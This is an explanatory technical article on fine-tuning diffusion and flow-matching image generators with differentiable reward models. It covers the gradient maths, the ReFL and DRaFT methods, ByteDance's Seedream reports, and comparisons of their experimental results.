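# Fine-tuning image generators by backpropagating a reward through the sampling steps

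## How image generators sample, and how a reward can train them

Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and use a neural network to remove it gradually, usually over about twenty to fifty steps. The network learns to do this by pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images, and the resulting generator is called the base model.

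A base model imitates its training images, which don't quite match what its users want. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) points out that web photographs often cut objects off at the edge or show them from odd angles, while people tend to prefer a centred subject. One remedy is to train the generator further using a reward model, a network or function that gives an image (usually with its prompt) a single score. This training changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher.

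When the reward model is differentiable, the derivative of the score with respect to the image, called the reward gradient, can be backpropagated through the sampling steps to find how to change the generator's weights. Methods that do this are called direct-gradient methods. The main alternative is reinforcement learning with policy gradients, which uses only the value of the score and raises the probability of samples that scored well.

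### From noise to image

Pretraining begins with a formula for spoiling images. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a noise image $\epsilon$ whose every value comes from a standard Gaussian distribution. The noised version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 at $t=0$ to nearly 0 at $t=T$, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. Sampling runs from $T$ down to 0, so the "late" steps are the ones nearest the clean image. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, the step number and the prompt $c$, using a squared-error loss.

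Given a prediction of the noise, one can solve the formula for the clean image. This gives the one-step estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

Suppose $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, and a pixel of value 1 receives noise of $-0.5$. Its noised value is 0.2. If the network predicts $-0.5$, the estimate is exactly 1; if it predicts $-0.4$, the estimate is 0.87. The formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, which is 1.33 here and about 10 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.1. The estimate is therefore poor early in sampling. It looks blurry because many clean images are compatible with the same very noisy one, and a network trained on squared error predicts something near their average.

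For this reason a sampler does not jump to the estimate and stop. It takes the estimate and puts most of the noise back, at the slightly lower level of the next step:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t).$$

This is the DDIM update, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced as a faster way to sample from an already trained diffusion model. The older DDPM sampler adds fresh random noise at each step. DDIM adds none, so the prompt and the starting noise $x_T$ fix the final image completely, and Song and colleagues got high-quality samples 10 to 50 times faster. Both samplers fit one template, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write as

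$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) + c_t\,\epsilon,$$

with $c_t = 0$ and $a_t = \alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t$ for DDIM. The template makes it plain that $x_t$ reaches the next step by two routes: once directly, scaled by a constant, and once through the network. Much of the difficulty of reward training comes from the route through the network.

Flow matching describes the same journey with a velocity. The noised image now lies on a straight line between the clean image and the noise, $x_t = (1-\sigma_t)x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$, with $\sigma_t$ running from 0 to 1. As $\sigma_t$ grows, the point moves at the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, and a network $v_\theta$ learns to predict that velocity. Sampling follows the predicted velocity backwards in short straight segments, a scheme known as Euler's method:

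$$x_{t-1} = x_t - (\sigma_t - \sigma_{t-1})\,v_\theta(x_t, c, t).$$

The one-step estimate takes a single Euler step from $x_t$ to the clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - \sigma_t v_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as one process with two noise schedules. With $\alpha_t = 1-\sigma_t$, the DDIM update is exactly the Euler step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the open models used in most reward-training experiments of 2023 and 2024, are diffusion models, while newer test beds such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching. Results about the gradient in one family carry over to the other with different coefficients.

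### Latents, the decoder and guidance

In these models $x_t$ is a latent, the compressed code that a pretrained autoencoder produces for an image. Rombach and colleagues, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), reduced the computation diffusion needs by running it on latents instead of pixels. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent $x_0$ into a picture. Reward models take pictures as input, so the reward gradient has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches any denoising step. It may also have to pass through a resizing operation. Wu and colleagues, for example, generated images at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 224 by 224 for scoring.

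The other complication is classifier-free guidance, which nearly all text-to-image sampling uses to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), trained a single network both with the condition and with an empty placeholder in its place. At sampling time the two predictions combine as

$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t),$$

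where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance weight. A positive $w$ pushes the sample away from what the network would have drawn without the prompt. The price is variety: stronger guidance improves the match to the prompt and reduces the diversity of the samples, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Each guided step also needs two network evaluations, and a method that backpropagates through a guided step has both of them to differentiate.

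### The objective and its gradient

The quantity to maximize is the average reward of the images that the generator makes, over prompts and over starting noise. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c,\; x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[\, r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c) \,\big],$$

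where $p_c$ is a set of training prompts, $r$ is the reward (the decoder counts as part of it from here on) and "sample" stands for the whole chain of denoising steps. Neither the choice of prompt nor the starting noise depends on $\theta$. The derivative can therefore move inside the average, and a training iteration is simple to describe: draw some prompts and noises, generate the images, differentiate each score with respect to the weights, and take a step uphill along the mean. Because the derivative runs through the sampling computation itself, the result is a pathwise gradient.

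The weights enter the computation once per step, and each entry affects everything downstream of it. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0} \left( \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2} \cdots \frac{\partial x_{t-2}}{\partial x_{t-1}} \right) \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the output of step $t$, with the input $x_t$ held fixed. The factors in brackets are Jacobians, matrices that show how each output value of a step responds to each input value. They carry the effect of step $t$ through the later steps to the final image. The bracket is empty for $t=1$, the last step of sampling, and holds 49 matrices for the first step of a fifty-step chain.

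A chain of two flow-matching steps shows the pieces. Let $h_2$ and $h_1$ be the lengths of the two segments, so that $x_1 = x_2 - h_2 v_\theta(x_2)$ and $x_0 = x_1 - h_1 v_\theta(x_1)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = -h_1 \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_1)}{\partial \theta} - h_2 \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_2)}{\partial \theta} + h_1 h_2\, \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_1)}{\partial x_1}\, \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_2)}{\partial \theta}.$$

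In *LeapAlign*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive an expression of this form and call the first two terms single-step gradients and the last one the nested gradient. The nested term accounts for how a change at the earlier step alters the network's input at the later one. In a toy case with one pixel, $v_\theta(x) = \theta x$, $\theta = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and both segments of length 0.5, the three terms are $-0.25$, $-0.5$ and $+0.25$, which sum to the true derivative, $-0.5$. Omitting the nested term gives $-0.75$, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

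With more steps the nested terms multiply, as they do in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly to its own output. Engineers train recurrent networks by "backpropagation through time", which means unrolling the repetitions and differentiating through all of them. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the sampling chain as a recurrent policy, and Clark and colleagues draw the same parallel. In both cases the gradient can explode or vanish as it passes through many steps. If every Jacobian stretched the gradient by 10 percent, 49 of them would enlarge it about 107 times; if each shrank it by 10 percent, less than one percent would survive. Clark and colleagues found that on Stable Diffusion 1.4 the gradient grew sharply with the number of steps it passed through. In *EasyTune* (2026), a study of diffusion models that generate human motion, the product of Jacobians decayed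 toward zero over many steps. Whether gradients grow or shrink depends on the model, so a fix designed for exploding gradients may not help where they vanish.

### Memory, and cutting the chain short

Backpropagation needs the activations, the intermediate values that the network computed in the forward pass. An ordinary pretraining step stores them for one network call, but reward training through the whole chain stores them for all $T$ calls, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Two general techniques reduce this memory use.

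Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. Hu and colleagues used it on large language models in *LoRA* (2021). A layer that computed $W_0 x$ now computes $W_0 x + BAx$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 8 gives 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The added part starts at zero, so the generator initially behaves exactly like the base model.

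Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only a few activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which takes more computing time. Clark and colleagues store only the input latent of each denoising step and rerun the network from it when the gradient reaches that step.

Backpropagating through fewer steps takes less computation. This can be done with a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. Clark and colleagues apply it to the latent $x_K$ as it enters step $K$. The generator still runs all $T$ steps to make the image, but only the terms $t = 1, \dots, K$ of the sum remain, and the backward pass goes through $K$ network calls instead of $T$. $K$ is called the truncation depth. Setting $K = T$ gives the full gradient, while $K = 1$ backpropagates through only the last step.

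The effect of the stop-gradient depends heavily on where it is placed. Placing it on the latent itself cuts off the gradient to every earlier step. Placing it only on the network's input leaves open the direct path through the $a_t x_t$ term of the template $a_t x_t + b_t\epsilon_\theta$, so early steps still receive a gradient, scaled by constants but not multiplied by any network Jacobians. In the two-step example, this second placement removes exactly the nested term. Neither placement gives the true gradient of $J$, and experiments are needed to determine whether a biased gradient of moderate size trains better than an exact one that may be enormous.

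### The scorers

Four reward models recur in the experiments, both as training targets and as checks on models trained with something else:

- The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 for visual appeal and takes no account of the prompt.
- ImageReward, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023 together with ReFL, one of the first direct-gradient methods, scores an image for its prompt according to learned human preferences.
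- HPSv2, the Human Preference Score v2, is a version of CLIP (a network that measures how well an image and a text match) fine-tuned on people's choices between images.
- PickScore is also a fine-tuned CLIP, trained on a different set of human choices, the Pick-a-Pic collection.

Papers report the scores on different scales, so an HPSv2 of 0.33 may appear as 3.3 or 33. HPSv2 and the later HPSv2.1 also give different scores for the same picture.

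### Three questions for any method

Direct-gradient methods all approximate the gradient of the objective above, but they differ in where they evaluate the reward, which sampling steps receive gradient, and how they keep the model near its starting point.

The reward model can score either the finished image or a one-step estimate of it made partway through sampling. Using the estimate avoids running the remaining steps, but the estimate can be blurry in a way that the reward model's training images were not, so the score may be unreliable.

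The early sampling steps determine a picture's layout, and the late steps determine its fine detail. A method that trains only on the last few steps can be stable and use little compute but still have trouble with a reward that depends on composition. Training the early steps requires either backpropagating through the long product of Jacobians or finding a way to avoid it.

The restraint matters because nothing in $J$ refers to the base model. The images that maximize a reward model's score may be very few, or may exploit its flaws. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, set out the standard correction, which subtracts a penalty for drifting away:

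$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of images after training, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $q$ has moved from $p_{\text{base}}$. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same objective as the usual one for language models trained on human feedback. The objective's exact solution is the tilted distribution, proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If two images were equally likely under the base model and one scores a point higher, that image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Many direct-gradient methods leave out the penalty and use looser limits. They may stop training early or, as in the loss that Liang and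 colleagues use, stop counting the reward once it passes a set threshold. These limits restrict how far the model moves without specifying the distribution it should reach.

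## ReFL: scoring a one-step estimate of the image

Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning) alongside the ImageReward model in *ImageReward* (April 2023). They call ReFL the first method to tune diffusion models directly from a scorer's feedback. ReFL scores the one-step estimate of the image at a late point in sampling and backpropagates through only the network call that produced the estimate.

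Xu and colleagues could already use ImageReward to pick the best of many images for a prompt, but generating dozens of images to keep one takes a lot of computation, so they wanted to train the generator itself. Language-model developers used a form of reinforcement learning that needs the probability of a whole output, which a latent diffusion model does not supply. Classifier guidance, which steers sampling with a classifier's gradient, needs a classifier trained on noisy latents, but people can't rank images that are still mostly noise.

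### When a partly denoised image can be judged

Xu and colleagues ran a 40-step sampler, predicted the clean image directly from the partly denoised one at successive steps, and scored each prediction with ImageReward. Up to step 15, counting from pure noise, every starting noise scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better ones began to score higher, but not clearly enough to predict how all the final images would turn out. From about step 30, the scores separated good starting noises from bad ones.

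The main plot shows this for one prompt, a mountain landscape, and an appendix plots a rank correlation against progress through denoising. The thresholds probably depend on the sampler, because the error in a one-step estimate grows with $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, and a sampler that spaces its noise levels differently would reach a usable estimate at a different step.

### One training iteration

The algorithm takes a set of prompts, a set of captioned images, the reward model $r$, a function $\phi$ that turns a reward into a loss, a weight $\lambda$ and a range of steps $[T_1, T_2]$. Each iteration runs as follows:

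1. Draw a captioned image, compute the ordinary denoising loss on it, and update the weights.
2. Draw a prompt $c$, pick a step $t$ at random from $[T_1, T_2]$, and sample a starting noise $x_T$.
3. Run the sampler from $x_T$ down to $x_t$ without recording any gradient.
4. Call the network once at step $t$ with gradients on, and form the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$.
5. Decode $\hat{x}_0$ into a picture and score it against the prompt.
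6. Multiply $\phi$ of the score by $\lambda$, backpropagate, and update the weights a second time.

The original listing splits the fourth item into two steps, first computing $x_{t-1}$ and then predicting the clean latent from it. With DDIM, the two steps are equivalent to the single one, because removing the predicted noise from $x_{t-1}$ gives the same $\hat{x}_0$.

Since the third item records no gradient, the backward pass treats $x_t$ as a constant. Differentiating the formula for the one-step estimate then gives

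$$\nabla_\theta r = -\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

This gradient contains no product of Jacobians from later denoising steps, so it cannot explode or vanish along the chain. Memory only has to hold the activations of one network call, the decoder and the reward model, however many steps the sampler takes. Skipping the remaining steps saves little computing time. With 40 steps and $t$ between 1 and 10, an iteration makes 31 to 40 network calls for the reward image, 35.5 on average, and differentiates one of them.

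At $t=1$ the estimate is the finished image, and the gradient is the same as with a truncation depth of $K=1$. At larger $t$ the formula instead gives the gradient of the reward for a prediction that the sampler would normally refine further. Clark and colleagues later treated ReFL as a special case of a more general algorithm.

Xu and colleagues give the same late training steps two different ranges. They describe them as steps 30 to 40, counting up from noise, but list them as $[1, 10]$ in their settings because the algorithm counts down from 40 to 0. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, also counts from the clean end when it restates the method, drawing $t$ from a range that starts at 0.

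Xu and colleagues justify picking the step at random by reporting that training was very unstable and the results were bad when they kept only the gradient of the last step. They give no figures for this, and Clark and colleagues got good results from the last step alone. The next section discusses this disagreement.

### Slowing the overfitting

ReFL has two safeguards against overfitting to the reward. The first is a denoising loss at the start of each iteration, the same squared-error loss as in pretraining. Xu and colleagues computed it on 625,000 images that they had selected by aesthetic score from LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web images. Half of each batch of 128 went to this loss and half to the reward. The second safeguard is the small reward weight, $\lambda = 0.001$. This value is hard to interpret alone because the reward gradient passes through a decoder and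 a reward model, so its size need not match that of the denoising gradient.

Unlike the KL penalty, the denoising loss only keeps the network good at denoising a chosen set of real images. ReFL therefore does not target a tilted distribution, and the final generator depends on the image set, $\lambda$ and the length of training.

Xu and colleagues write the reward loss as $\lambda\,\phi(r)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Minimizing this loss would lower the reward, so a working version needs a minus sign somewhere. *OneReward* (2025), a paper on image generation inside masked regions, reproduces the formula in the same form. Putting the minus sign outside the ReLU gives $-\max(r, 0)$, which has no gradient for images that score below zero. Putting it inside gives $\max(-r, 0)$, which has no gradient for images that score above zero. ImageReward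 scores are roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so either choice would leave out a large share of the images.

### The human evaluation

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method for one epoch, on sets of 20,000 samples. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. They then generated images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 prompts designed to be difficult, and annotators ranked the models' images for each prompt.

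They compared ReFL with three other ways of using the same reward model, all of which change the training data or its weighting:

- Dataset filtering generates several images per prompt and fine-tunes on the best and the worst, with the words "Weird image" added to the prompts of the worst so that the model learns to tell them apart.
- Reward weighting fine-tunes on generated images and multiplies each one's loss by its reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
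- RAFT generates 100,000 images, ten for each prompt, fine-tunes on the 10,000 that score best, and can repeat the cycle.

The annotators preferred ReFL's images to the base model's in 58.8 percent of comparisons on the real users' prompts.

| Method | Win rate against the base model, real-user prompts | Win rate, designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
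| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline to overfitting over repeated rounds. They fault reward weighting because it gives poor images a smaller weight instead of removing their influence.

ReFL beat dataset filtering, the strongest baseline, in only 52 percent of direct comparisons on the real-user prompts. The published win counts imply about 370 decided comparisons for each pair of methods, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points if the comparisons were independent. ReFL's win over the base model is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its win over dataset filtering could easily be. Xu and colleagues also ran the baselines themselves, and note that RAFT and reward weighting had beaten the base model in their inventors' tests, which used simpler prompts.

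The experiment compared ReFL's reward gradient only with indirect uses of the same reward. None of the baselines was a policy-gradient method, so the results don't show whether ReFL would beat reinforcement learning.

A second evaluation in the appendix compares ReFL with selection, where ImageReward picks the best of 64 images from the untuned base model. On real-user prompts, selection won against a single base-model image 73.3 percent of the time, and ReFL won 58.4 percent of the time. The average ImageReward score was 0.11 for the base model, 0.61 after ReFL and 1.34 for the selected images. ReFL thus achieved about two fifths of the score gain from selection while generating one image instead of 64.

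The same appendix reports ReFL runs on two other reward models, PickScore and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2. Both runs raised the ImageReward score, to 0.46 and 0.47. Neither trained on ImageReward, so the increase suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. On the designed prompts, the generator trained on PickScore scored slightly higher on ImageReward (0.491) than the generator trained on ImageReward itself (0.482).

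### Reward hacking in later tests

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL raised ImageReward scores quickly but taught the generator to make over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and it shows examples from successive stages of training. This reward hacking fits ReFL's design, which sends gradient only to the last quarter of sampling. Those steps determine fine texture more than layout, so texture is the easiest thing for ReFL to change.

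Researchers have nonetheless kept using ReFL. *ImageReFL* (2025), which tries to recover the variety that reward training removes, calls ReFL one of the most effective approaches, even after later modifications. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, still lists direct reward gradients among the methods for training on human feedback and warns that a fixed reward model can lead to reward hacking.

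### ReFL at ByteDance

*Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports that ByteDance optimized its commercial image generator directly on the scores of several reward models, in a procedure "akin to" ReFL. The company also tried DDPO, a policy-gradient method, and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. It judged its own procedure efficient and effective for optimizing several rewards together, but published no numbers for the comparison.

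Seedream 2.0 used three reward models, all based on a CLIP that handles Chinese and English. One scored how well the image matched the prompt, another scored aesthetics, and the third, used only for prompts that asked for text, scored how well the text was rendered. To keep training stable, the team tuned the learning rates, chose a suitable denoising step and averaged the weights over time. They do not list the pretraining loss that Xu and colleagues relied on among these measures. They also trained the text encoder together with the image network, which they say improved both prompt-following and aesthetics.

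They dealt with the reward models' flaws by retraining. After a round of optimization, annotators compared images from the improved generator, and the team trained a new reward model that took account of the bad cases before the next round. This gives the reward model examples of whatever the generator has learned to exploit, but it requires new annotation each round. The team used a similar process, with a reward for texture, to train a separate network that enlarged the images from 512 to 1,024 pixels. The team's plots show all the reward scores rising steadily, but the team gives no separate figure for how much this stage added in human judgments.

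The next version replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The reward is the probability that this model answers "Yes" to an instruction about the image. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) tests reward models from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters and describes the post-training stages as similar to those of Seedream 2.0.

Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) supply the missing measurements in *RewardDance*, and state that they use the ReFL algorithm. Their reward model sees the new image and a reference, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. Before reward training, the generator makes several candidate references for each prompt, and the reward model picks the best by comparing them in pairs.

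Human evaluators checked whether the images showed the key elements of their prompts. Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 out of 100 before reward training, 74.9 after training with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and 84.8 with a 26-billion-parameter one. FLUX.1-dev, an open model from another company, went from 67.0 to 70.7 and 73.6 with reward models of the same two sizes. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions, Seedream 3.0 rose from 0.69 to 0.79. Evaluators also judged how well text-to-video clips from ByteDance's video generator Seedance matched their prompts. The share who preferred the trained version was 28 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the untrained one with the smallest reward model, and 49 points higher with the largest.

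So ReFL barely improved Seedream with a weak reward model but improved it a lot with a strong one. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on preference data unlike its training data predicted the gain better than its accuracy on similar data. They also compared training with a search that uses the reward model to prune weak candidates during sampling. With the largest reward model, the search raised Seedream's score to 80.5, while training raised it to 84.8. In the 2023 experiment, selection beat ReFL by a wide margin, but the two experiments used different generators, reward models and search procedures.

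They also argue that larger reward models resist reward hacking. Their evidence is that late in training, rewards still varied widely with the 26-billion-parameter model but had settled into a narrow band with the smallest models. This evidence is indirect, because a reward model that spreads its scores more widely would produce the same pattern even if the pictures were no more varied.

ByteDance's later *Seedream 4.0* (2025) does not specify which method trained the model on human feedback. It cites *ImageReward* and *RewardDance* alongside two policy-gradient methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO shares several authors with *RewardDance*, so by late 2025 some of the same researchers were working on both approaches.

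## DRaFT: backpropagating through all fifty steps or only the last

Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) in September 2023, five months after ReFL. ReFL scores a prediction of the image made partway through sampling, while DRaFT runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished image. The original form of DRaFT then backpropagates through all fifty sampling steps, which gives the true gradient of the average reward $J$. They also tried backpropagating through fewer steps, and using all fifty did worst. Using only the last step gave a much higher reward, and they judged it the best tradeoff between reward and computation.

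### One algorithm for four methods

Clark and colleagues wrote a single training loop that covers ReFL and three forms of DRaFT. The main choice is the step $s$ at which the stop-gradient sits. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $c$ and a starting noise $x_T$, and set $s$.
2. Run the DDIM sampler from $x_T$, and apply the stop-gradient to $x_s$ on reaching step $s$.
3. For ReFL only, form the one-step estimate at step $s$, treat it as the finished image and leave the loop.
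4. Score the image and compute $g = \nabla_\theta r(x_0, c)$.
5. For DRaFT-LV only, add the extra gradients described below to $g$.
6. Update the weights by gradient ascent, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The published listing subtracts $\eta g$ in the last item, which would lower the reward. This must be a slip, since the text describes gradient ascent. The experiments replaced the plain update with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients.

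| Method | Stop-gradient placed on | Image scored | Network calls differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | $x_T$ | Finished image | $T$ |
| DRaFT-K | $x_K$ | Finished image | $K$ |
| DRaFT-LV | $x_1$ | Finished image and $n$ re-noised versions of it | $1+n$ |
| ReFL | $x_s$, with $s$ random between 1 and $m$ | One-step estimate | 1 |

DRaFT-K with $K=T$ is full DRaFT, and ReFL with $m=1$ is identical to DRaFT-1. In their ReFL runs, Clark and colleagues set $m$ to 20 of 50 steps, a wider range than the last 10 of 40 steps used in the original ReFL work.

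With $K=1$, each training iteration runs the network forward 50 times and backward once. With $K=50$ and gradient checkpointing, it runs the network forward 50 times, then backward 50 times, repeating the 50 forward calls along the way to recompute the activations. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, $K=50$ needs roughly four times as much network computation per iteration as $K=1$.

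Full DRaFT has the theoretical advantage of being an unbiased estimator of the gradient, according to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which expresses many reward-training methods in one common form. DRaFT-K uses less memory but loses this property. A full-depth gradient can also train settings of the sampler itself. Clark and colleagues used it to learn a separate guidance weight for every step and a replacement for the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, but neither improved results much at large scale.

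### Getting more from the last step

A single image gives a noisy estimate of the average gradient. Generating more images would reduce the noise, but each one takes fifty steps. DRaFT-LV (the letters stand for "low variance") instead reuses the image it already has. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, as in pretraining, and denoises it again with one network call:

$$x_1 = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{sg}(x_0) + \sigma_1\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_1 - \sigma_1\,\epsilon_\theta(x_1, c, 1)}{\alpha_1},$$

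where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The reward model scores $\hat{x}_0$, and its gradient joins the sum. The procedure repeats $n$ times with new noise, so $n=2$ gives three gradients in total, counting the one from the original last step.

With $n=2$, Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10 percent more computation. Again assuming that a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward calls, an iteration of DRaFT-1 takes the equivalent of 52 forward calls. DRaFT-LV's two extra forward and two extra backward passes add 6 more, or about 12 percent, before counting the reward model.

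The combined gradient is a sum in the paper and an average in the conference slides by Clark and colleagues. The two differ only by a constant factor, which Adam mostly cancels. All the re-noised images share one prompt and have nearly the same composition, so the extra gradients can only average out variation from the noise at the last step. They can't replace a larger variety of prompts and starting noises.

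Each extra example also needs its own pass through the reward model, which would take a lot of compute with a large one. Clark and colleagues therefore tried computing the reward's derivative with respect to the pixels once, on the finished image, and reusing it for every re-noised version. Training was unstable and the model did not learn effectively. They suspect that the derivative at the re-noised image differs too much from the derivative at the original, even though the two images are close. If so, the reward gradient varies sharply between nearly identical images, which would also explain why averaging several gradients helps so much.

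### The HPSv2 experiment

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps and a guidance weight of 7.5 for both training and testing. They added LoRA to the feedforward and cross-attention layers of the denoising network and left the text encoder and image decoder unchanged. They used 16-bit numbers for the frozen weights and 32-bit numbers for the LoRA weights. They also applied weight decay, which pulls the LoRA weights toward zero. LoRA weights of zero leave the base model unchanged, so weight decay mildly limits how far the generator drifts from it.

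DRaFT's small runs took 2,000 training steps with 4 images per batch and a LoRA rank of 8, and finished in about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPUv4 accelerators. One of these runs used the LAION aesthetic score as its reward, and there DRaFT needed far fewer images than the policy-gradient method DDPO. Others used rewards such as image compressibility and object detection. The large runs took 10,000 steps with 16 images per batch and a LoRA rank of 32, and finished in about eight hours on sixteen chips.

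The main experiment was a set of large runs with HPSv2 as the reward model. The training prompts came from HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, and the test prompts came from the HPSv2 benchmark, which covers animation, concept art, paintings and photographs.

| Generator | Mean HPSv2 | Photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2695 | 0.2727 |
| DRaFT, $K=50$ | 0.3033 | 0.3013 |
| DRaFT, $K=30$ | 0.3116 | 0.3096 |
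| DRaFT, $K=10$ | 0.3431 | 0.3369 |
| DRaFT, $K=5$ | 0.3500 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT, $K=1$ | 0.3467 | 0.3400 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | 0.3374 |
| DRaFT-LV, $n=2$ | 0.3536 | 0.3480 |

Backpropagating through all fifty steps raised the score above those of untuned generators stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.4, such as SDXL Base 0.9 at 0.2773, but the gain was only about two fifths of that from backpropagating through the last five ($K=5$). Five steps gave the best score, though only slightly better than one. Clark and colleagues preferred using only the last step because it needs less computation and no gradient checkpointing. DRaFT-LV scored higher than all the other runs. It also beat two methods that leave the generator's weights unchanged: picking the best of 16 images, and DOODL, which optimizes the starting noise for each image and makes generation about 60 times slower.

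These numbers measure success on the reward that the generators trained on. Photographs were the highest-scoring category for the base model and became the lowest after training with any of these methods, which fits Clark and colleagues' observation that HPSv2 encourages colourful and less photorealistic pictures. A harder test is to train on one reward model and score with another. After training on PickScore, the mean HPSv2 score was 0.2875 for DRaFT-1 and 0.2870 for DRaFT-LV. Clark and colleagues describe this transfer as fairly good, but the gain was less than a quarter of that from training on HPSv2 directly, and DRaFT-LV no longer beat DRaFT-1. Changing the training prompts mattered much less. Generators trained on HPSv2 with prompts from Pick-a-Pic reached 0.3332 and 0.3349.

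### Why deeper backpropagation did worse

Backpropagating through more steps hurt performance on the aesthetic score as well as on HPSv2. In the small runs on the aesthetic score, performance fell as $K$ increased beyond 10. All these comparisons use the same number of training steps at each depth, so large $K$ took more computation and gave a worse result.

Clark and colleagues attribute the problem to exploding gradients, which they observed on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *You Only Look One Step* (2025), which proposes a shortcut for passing gradients through a sampler, also reports that gradients grow sharply on Stable Diffusion.

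Take the earlier example of a gradient that grows by 10 percent at every step it passes back through. After 5 steps it is $1.1^5 \approx 1.6$ times its original size, and after all 50 it is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ times as large. Now suppose that the weights have a direct effect of size 1 at every step. The total gradient adds up these effects, each amplified by the later steps it passed through:

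$$1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{K-1} = \frac{1.1^K - 1}{0.1}.$$

The total is 1 for $K=1$, about 6 for $K=5$, 16 for $K=10$ and 1,164 for $K=50$. With full backpropagation ($K=50$), the ten earliest sampling steps, when the image is still close to noise, supply 62 percent of the total, and the ten latest supply 1.4 percent.

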